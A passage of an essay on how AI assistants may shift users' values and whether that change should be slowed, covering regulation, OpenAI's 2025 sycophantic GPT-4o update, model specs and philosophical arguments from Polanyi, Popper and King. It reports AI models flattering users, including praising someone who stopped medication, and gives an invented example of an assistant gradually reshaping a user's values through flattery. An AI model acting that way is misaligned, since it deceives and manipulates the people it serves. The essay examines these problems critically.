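China's rules come closer to protecting the outside sources that the test relies on, because they protect users' relationships with friends and relatives, who are one such check on AI influence. Providers may not flatter users so much that the users become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer, and they may not make replacing social contact or controlling users' psychology a goal of their service. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but officials can also order a service to close.

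The same rules also forbid content that goes against "core socialist values" and require training data to conform to them. This limits the direction of AI's influence but not its pace, and would tend to anchor users to values the state has chosen.

AI companies have their own frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risks, alongside hacking, weapons and autonomous behaviour. The company dropped persuasion from the list in April 2025, saying it would handle the problem through its rules for users and for how models behave. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework. This category covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe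 harm on a large scale. A slight influence on the values of a billion users would probably not meet that definition, because the framework covers deliberate misuse and severe harm.

### When the model changes overnight

By updating a single model, a developer can change the advice that hundreds of millions of people receive. OpenAI did this by accident on 25 April 2025, when it released a new version of GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they told it, including absurd business ideas and one person's announcement that they had stopped taking medication. Shibu (2025), in *Is Your ChatGPT Session Going On Too Long?*, called the responses overly flattering and out of touch. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

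OpenAI later explained that it had started using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some of its expert testers felt the model's tone was slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery, and a small group of users who tried the new version first seemed to like it.

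That trial was a staged release, the usual proposal for slowing changes in AI behaviour. OpenAI had used the method on a larger scale in 2019, when it published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months so that people could look for misuse before the largest came out. A staged release gives people time to find a problem, but the time helps only if they look for the right one. In the later trial, approval was a poor measure of a model that flattered people, because the flattery itself could win their approval.

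The flattery fits anchoring better than simultaneous change, since the model agreed with each user's existing views. Nobody measured whether it altered anyone's values in those few days. OpenAI caught the problem quickly because it was obvious in single conversations. If a model slightly changed everyone's idea of loyalty, users might have no odd screenshots to share, and the developer might have replaced the model several times before researchers found the shift.

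Withdrawing a model can also be abrupt. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored access for paying subscribers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could be hundreds of thousands of people, and some of them protested again.

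Two weeks is long enough to say goodbye or save old conversations, but a person might need months or years to settle a changed value. China's rules require providers to warn users before ending a human-like service, but don't specify how far in advance. They also require a new safety assessment when new technology significantly changes a service. The assessment covers security measures, training data, hours of use and the handling of users in crisis, among other things, but not changes in users' values or in the advice they receive.

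Keeping old models available would let people choose when to switch, so a whole population would not change advisers in the same week. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can already do this for a time by choosing a dated version that stays the same. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of every model it releases for as long as the company exists, but this doesn't give the public access to the models. Old models can also be worse advisers. Some people wanted GPT-4o back because it was so warm and agreeable, but an adviser that always agrees is little help to people testing their values.

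### One document for everyone

Developers also write guidelines for how their models should behave, and a change to these guidelines can eventually reach every user. Even a short edit can matter, since Tsirtsis and colleagues traced Grok's uneven treatment of abortion to a single guideline.

In a February 2025 revision of its Model Spec, OpenAI told models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and presented the revision as a commitment to intellectual freedom. In October 2026, it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values because instructions can't cover every situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*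 (2026) describes human agency as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves."

The same revision added guidance on using conversations and memories to work out what a person wants. That should make advice more relevant, but it could also lead an assistant to hold someone to their earlier values, as in Tomašev and colleagues' model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the October revision probably did not change behaviour suddenly.

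Anthropic is more explicit about scale in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and encourage independent thinking, partly because Claude talks to so many people that it could influence society far more than any individual with the same opinions. Anthropic also notes that copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. As a test for manipulation, it suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. This test would rule out the kind of hidden persuasion that Velez and colleagues studied, but it wouldn't catch a bias that neither the model nor its developer had noticed.

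These documents state aims that training doesn't always achieve. OpenAI's Model Spec already included an instruction not to flatter users when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Neither document sets a numerical limit on influence or commits the company that wrote it to checking whether users' values have changed.

Unlike most of the other measures, one of OpenAI's policies addresses adjustment. In August 2025 OpenAI said that when someone brings ChatGPT a high-stakes personal decision, it should help them think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons. A person wondering whether to leave their husband would have to consider what else they care about before settling on an answer. If this works, it lets people test a change properly without limiting how many changes they make. But ChatGPT still chooses the questions, and their order could favour some values.

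### Five to ten years between models

The most direct proposal for slowing AI releases dates from the spring of 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. It rests on the idea that an economy has an "adaptive limit", a maximum rate at which it can absorb new technology, because prices, contracts, jobs and education take years to adjust. Releasing a second major model before society has absorbed the first therefore brings little extra benefit and adds risks such as sudden unemployment. ChatGPT had come out only a few months before GPT-4, and society would need five to ten years to absorb ChatGPT under the proposal's estimate. On this view, OpenAI could have held GPT-4 back until sometime between 2028 and 2033 with little loss.

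The proposed remedy was to cap growth in the computing power used to train the largest models at 58% a year, enough to double it every 18 months. GPT-4 would then have come out in March 2029, six years later than it did. Computing power growing at that rate increases about 16-fold in six years, so the limit in 2023 would have been roughly a sixteenth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

The figure of five to ten years was a rough intuition based on how long people spend at university, stay in a job or keep a politician in office. It concerned the economy rather than values. Critics also replied that society needn't absorb each model separately. A company that has never used AI can start with the newest system, just as many countries adopted mobile phones without first building a full landline network.

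Even if society takes seven years to absorb a model, it also doesn't follow that models should come out seven years apart. By Little's law, one major release a year would leave about seven being absorbed at any time. The argument includes no estimate of how many society can cope with at once, so it doesn't show that seven is too many. To design a similar limit for values, researchers would need to know how long people take to settle a change and how many unsettled changes they can manage, and nobody has measured either.

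Spacing releases further apart could also make each one more disruptive. A cap of 58% a year wouldn't stop a company from waiting five years and then releasing a model trained with ten times the computing power of the last. If all its users switched in the same week, they might face more changes at once than they would with a small update every few months.

The computing power used to train a model is a poor measure of its influence. OpenAI produced the flattering version of GPT-4o by updating an existing model with different training signals, so a limit on the size of the largest training runs would not have delayed it.

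## Is slower value change better?

The proposal to leave years between AI models rests on the older idea that a change people could absorb slowly may ruin them if it comes fast. The economic historian Karl Polanyi made a well-known case for this idea in *The Great Transformation* (1944), using the history of English farming.

From the late fifteenth century, English landlords fenced off fields that villagers had farmed in common, often to graze sheep. Polanyi thought this enclosure was an improvement in the long run. Enclosed land was worth two or three times as much, and the wool supplied a cloth industry that employed some of the people who had lost their land. But families could lose their homes and fields before they found that work, and whether they survived until then depended on "the relative rates of change and adjustment". The Crown fought enclosure for about 150 years, and later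 historians dismissed the effort as futile because enclosure went ahead anyway. Polanyi replied that the Crown's achievement was to slow enclosure down, since "the rate of change is often of no less importance than the direction".

How many changes are open at once depends on the comparison Polanyi makes. But his evidence that the Crown slowed enclosure is weak. He gives no figures for how fast enclosure would have gone without the laws, and he reports that landlords packed juries with their own servants and could escape a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across a field.

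In a foreword to the 2001 edition of Polanyi's book, the economist Joseph Stiglitz gives 1990s Russia as a modern example. Reformers introduced free markets before the government had built the laws and institutions that markets need. The economy shrank by almost half, and the poverty rate rose from 2% to nearly 50%. Poland also reformed very quickly and recovered within a few years, so speed can't be the whole explanation.

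The philosopher Karl Popper had a different reason for wanting small steps. He thought people learn from them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains his contrast between "piecemeal social engineering", which reforms one institution at a time, and "utopian" engineering, which remodels a whole society from a blueprint. In a passage that Econlib quotes, the piecemeal reformer goes step by step, "carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved". If a government changes its schools, courts and taxes in the same year and crime then rises, nobody can tell which reform was responsible. Popper thought utopian planners would meet so many surprises that they would have to improvise, and would end up trying to remould people to fit the plan.

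This argument supports taking steps separately rather than slowly, since a reformer can take the next step as soon as the results of the last are in. Experiments can even separate the effects of changes made together. A company that altered five features of an assistant could give each feature to a random half of its users and estimate what each one did. It could not do this if it gave all five to everybody on the same day.

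The line between piecemeal and utopian is also hard to draw in practice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, while Popper was writing these books he counted the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal.

### Neurath the planner

Neurath had no such caution about the economy. Sandner (2019), in *Science and Socialism*, describes the plan that Neurath and two colleagues drew up in February 1919 for the "total socialization" of Saxony, with 21 draft laws. A central office would plan production and distribution, and its plan would replace profit as the guide. Neurath thought that socialization should begin immediately and that a single region could start without waiting for its neighbours. Saxony's left-wing government turned him down, and he took the idea to Bavaria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Economy* confirms that he rejected gradual change and partial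 socialization, unlike the prominent socialists Karl Kautsky and Otto Bauer.

Neurath had already used the boat image in 1913, and he published its fullest version two years after the Saxon plan, so he evidently saw no conflict between the image and the plan. One reason is that the plan would have changed institutions but left in place the values by which people could judge it. In 1928 he wrote that people justify a decision by its fit with "the whole pattern of personal life of which we approve". If that pattern stays in place, the piecemeal condition can hold for values even while the whole economy changes.

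Neurath also meant to reuse much of the existing economy. He wanted to bring all industries under government control without immediately expropriating the owners or replacing expert managers with workers' councils. His methods came from the war economy, in which governments had already planned production by counting goods instead of money.

Because Neurath thought knowledge has no secure foundation, he was also modest about plans for society. Ferreira da Cunha argues in *Imagination and Fiction in Otto Neurath's Scientific Utopianism* that if no knowledge is guaranteed, it can't guarantee a single correct plan for society either. Neurath therefore wanted planners to develop "whole teams of utopias" and compare them.

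Neurath had a reason to distrust reform in small steps. He asked whether a country should save its coal or spare its workers, and answered that it depends on whether water power or solar heat is likely to replace the coal. The worth of one decision depends on others, so a reformer who judges each separately may reject a combination that would have worked. The same could be true of values. If a family adopted a blunter idea of honesty without also becoming more forgiving, the change might do only harm.

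So the boat and the plan are compatible, but Popper's objection still applies. Comparing plans on paper doesn't reveal what will go wrong when people try to live by one. Jan Philipp Dapprich, in a thesis excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Social Engineering*, suggests using computer models to study institutions that don't exist yet, which would help only as far as the models resemble real people. Neurath never got to properly test his plan, because troops crushed the Bavarian revolution within weeks of his appointment. By the time he was in exile, he had moved towards the more modest claim that prices alone are not enough for rational decisions about labour and goods.

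### "Wait" and "never"

Martin Luther King Jr. gave the classic answer to people who recommend patience. In April 1963, eight white clergymen in Alabama called the civil rights demonstrations in Birmingham "unwise and untimely". King replied from the city's jail in a letter he later included in *Why We Can't Wait* (1964). For Black Americans, he wrote, "Wait" had almost always meant "Never". He objected to the white moderate who "believes he can set the timetable for another man's freedom". He also denied that time improves anything by itself, since people can use it well or badly. This is a problem for any limit on the pace of value change, because people may waste the extra time.

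The abolition of slavery is a good test of King's view, because Britain tried to do it gradually. In 1792 the House of Commons voted to end the slave trade, but only after inserting the word "gradually". The trade went on until 1807, and in those years British ships carried off more than half a million Africans. Historians disagree about whether an immediate ban could have passed. When Parliament abolished slavery itself in most of the empire, from 1834, it made most of the freed people work for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" for several more years. Antigua freed everyone at once, and the disorder that planters elsewhere had predicted did not follow, though many freed people had no land and had to keep working for the plantations.

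Polanyi and King seem to disagree about speed, but perhaps only because they considered different victims. Enclosure hurt the poor, and slowing it gave them time to adjust. Slavery and segregation also hurt the people with the least power, but slowing the end of these practices gave everyone else time to adjust. A comparison of the rate of change with the adjustment time is incomplete unless it specifies whose adjustment counts and what other people suffer in the meantime.

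The piecemeal condition would not have required delay in either of King's causes. Abolitionists and civil rights leaders mostly appealed to values their audience already professed, such as Christian charity and the equality in the Declaration of Independence. A listener could change one conviction overnight and still have nearly all the others to test it against. This was harder for a slaveholder, because his ideas of honour, property and family all depended on slavery. But that difficulty did not justify keeping anyone enslaved while he reconsidered.

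A numerical speed limit is cruder than the condition and could well have blocked such a change. Its defenders can reply that they want to limit only the influence of AI systems, leaving people free to persuade one another at any speed. That would exempt King's letter, but human influence is becoming harder to separate from AI influence. Most cases will fall somewhere between a campaigner asking a chatbot to draft a letter, where the argument is still the campaigner's own, and a chatbot raising the subject unprompted with a million users, where the influence is the system's.

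### Whatever is already in place

A limit on the speed of value change protects the values people hold when it begins, so it isn't neutral, even though it slows change in every direction. If those values are bad, people keep them for longer.

In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test, a way to detect status quo bias. Someone who thinks that raising a quantity would be bad should ask whether lowering it would be good. If they think both would be bad, they need to explain why the present level is about right. People who fear that AI will speed up moral change can apply the test by asking whether they also wish that change had been slower before AI. Few would want, for example, American opinion on same-sex marriage to have taken twice as long to shift.

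Courts, schools and families have had generations to adapt to the ordinary pace of value change, and nobody knows how they would cope with one ten times faster. That is a reason for caution about large departures from the ordinary pace, but it doesn't show that the ordinary pace is best.

Avoiding value change isn't always possible either. In *1. Premise one*, the researcher Nora Ammann (2023) argues that people have to form new values because they keep meeting situations they have never considered. If AI creates unfamiliar situations faster, such as the chance to talk with an imitation of a dead parent, a strict limit on value change could leave people with no considered view of choices they already have to make.

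The strongest reason for delay applies to changes that people could not undo. Delaying a good change by five years deprives society of five years of its benefits, but an irreversible bad change does harm indefinitely. That could justify special caution about, say, writing a new moral outlook into systems that will teach every child. It gives much less support to a general speed limit, because people can reverse many changes of mind. It also counts against anchoring, since an old mistake that AI keeps repeating to people may be just as hard to undo as a new one.

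### Small steps to a bad end

Slow change can also go wrong without anyone noticing. A limit of 0.02 a year on a scale from 0 to 1 would still let someone move from one end to the other in fifty years.

Suppose a man lets his assistant read his calendar, then his messages, and a few years later lets it listen to his family's arguments and advise on them. He compares each step with the one before and finds little difference, but he would have refused the last step if anyone had proposed it at the beginning. He may have tested every change against his other values, but the assistant had been changing those too. The slow pace gave him plenty of time to check for consistency, but it didn't give him an independent standard to check against.

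He could guard against this by writing down what he values and why, then rereading it after five years. But he shouldn't reject a new value just because his earlier self would have. Many adults in 1950 would have rejected views about women's work that they sincerely held by 1990, and they were right to change. He should instead ask whether he can say what he has learned that his earlier self didn't know. MacIntyre similarly expected the new beliefs of a tradition in crisis to explain why the old ones failed. If the man can say only that the new value came to seem normal, he has reason to reconsider it.

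### Who sets the pace?

Whoever decides how fast is too fast gains power over what others come to believe. Polanyi admired the Crown for protecting the poor from enclosure, but he also reports that it deliberately used the issue to strengthen itself against the gentry in a struggle over who should govern. A government that could limit the pace of moral change might likewise judge changes too fast because it disliked them. China's rules on human-like AI restrict political content as well as emotional dependence, which shows how easily control over influence and control over opinion can go together.

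Popper argued that central planning concentrates power, and that the powerful then silence criticism and so lose the information they need to correct their mistakes. A regulator that slowed the spread of objections to its own rules would have the same problem.

Limiting only one developer might do little, because its users can leave. Suppose one company has 60% of users and shifts some value of theirs by 0.05 on average, while a rival has the other 40% and shifts it by 0.10. The average shift across all users is 0.07. A regulator then forces the first company to cut its shift to 0.02, and a third of its users move to the rival. The overall average falls only to 0.068, and the less careful company now has most of the users.

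Users might stay or leave, depending on what the limit removes. In the eight-week experiment with hidden persuasion, people became slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot that used it, so a company that stopped such persuasion might lose no users. Removing flattery might drive some away, since some users protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which tended to flatter them.

A limit would be less open to abuse if it covered every large developer, if the regulator had to publish its measurements, and if it expired unless legislators renewed it. Legislators could also forbid the regulator from considering which views were gaining support. These safeguards would not stop a government determined to misuse the power, but they would make the misuse easier to see.

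### How the change comes about

A rival view holds that we should judge a change in values by whether it comes about in an acceptable way, not by how fast it happens.

Ammann distinguishes three forms of value change. In replacement, a new value displaces an old one, as when someone gives up meat after changing her mind about the moral standing of animals. In development, a person adds a value without losing any, such as by coming to value compassion as well as courage. In refinement, a person keeps a value but understands it better, as when someone who thought honesty meant not saying false things realises that it also rules out misleading people with true ones. A limit on the number of value changes would treat all three alike, though a refinement probably disturbs the rest of a person's outlook least.

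In the next post of the same series, Ammann argues that some value changes are legitimate, and that a change is illegitimate to the extent that the process behind it undermines the person's ability to determine their own course. Speed may be a clue that this is happening, but it doesn't itself make the change illegitimate.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) apply a related idea to institutions as well as AI. They want both to serve what people value, and they blame many failures on treating values as mere preferences. A record of someone's choices may show that they put career before relationships, but not whether they did so out of ambition or under pressure from others. If values are only preferences, a society's rejection of slavery looks like an arbitrary shift in taste. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which would also record reasons, for instance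 that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible. Such models should help distinguish changes a person would endorse after further deliberation from changes caused by pressure or manipulation.

They complain that elections and regulation take years or decades to correct problems while technology changes quickly. They want to speed up the correction, which is almost the reverse of imposing a speed limit. This would in effect reduce the number of open changes by shortening the adjustment time. It avoids King's objection because nobody has to wait for a good change.

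The test of endorsement is the weak point, because nobody can observe what a person would think after further deliberation. If they deliberate with the assistant that changed their values, their approval proves little. Someone also has to decide which influences count as manipulation, which raises the problem of power again. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

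### One change, made two ways

The example of two invented sisters, Ana and Ruth, shows where the views differ. Both at first believe they must care for their ageing father at home, and later come to believe that a good nursing home would meet their duty to him.

Ana changes her mind in an evening, when a chatbot points out that a duty to make sure someone is well cared for is not a duty to provide all the care oneself. Over the next few days she asks a doctor what her father will need and talks to her brother. She also talks to her father, who says he would rather have her company than her nursing. The new view fits what she has long believed about respecting other people's wishes.

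Ruth's values change a little each month over two years. Her assistant often tells her how much she has already given, how few people would have done as much, and how rarely she thinks of herself, but it never offers an argument. She doesn't ask her father anything during that time.

A speed limit forbids Ana's change and allows Ruth's, which is backwards. A cap on distance treats both changes the same, since Ana and Ruth end up in the same place. The legitimacy view gets both cases right. So does a cap on the number of changes open at once, if "open" means not yet tested against the person's other values. Ana's change is open for a few days, while Ruth's is still open after two years.

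Suppose Ana has nine more conversations like this in the same fortnight, about her marriage, her religion, her job and so on. Every argument is careful and honest, and she is free to reject each one, so the legitimacy view gives no obvious reason to object to any of them. But if each argument has an independent 10% chance of containing a mistake, the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 65%. Going slower would let her discover that one argument was wrong before she used its conclusion to judge the next, even though it would not make the arguments any better. This is Popper's reason for taking one step at a time.

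| | Speed limit | Legitimacy | Changes open at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, one argument | Forbids | Allows | One, for a few days |
| Ruth, two years of flattery | Allows | Forbids | One, for two years or more |
| Ana, ten arguments in a fortnight | Forbids | Allows each | Up to ten |

A defender of the legitimacy view could answer that ten such arguments in a fortnight would overwhelm Ana's judgment, so the process isn't legitimate. That seems right, but it makes pace matter again, as part of legitimacy. The rule would then be that people need enough time to test what they are asked to accept, and may change their values as fast as that testing allows.

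Other people need time too. Even if Ana's ten new convictions are all sound, her husband and children still have to work out how to live with them. A legitimate change in one person can happen before anyone else has had a chance to respond, and Ana would rely partly on their responses to find out whether she was wrong.

Pace is also useful in practice because outsiders can measure it more easily than legitimacy. By surveying users regularly, a company or regulator could find that thousands of them had changed their view of family duty in the month after a new release, even if it couldn't tell whether they had good reasons. It could then investigate what the assistant had been telling people, without treating the sudden shift itself as a violation. This method would flag ten thousand people like Ana, most of whom might turn out to be fine, but it would miss Ruth.
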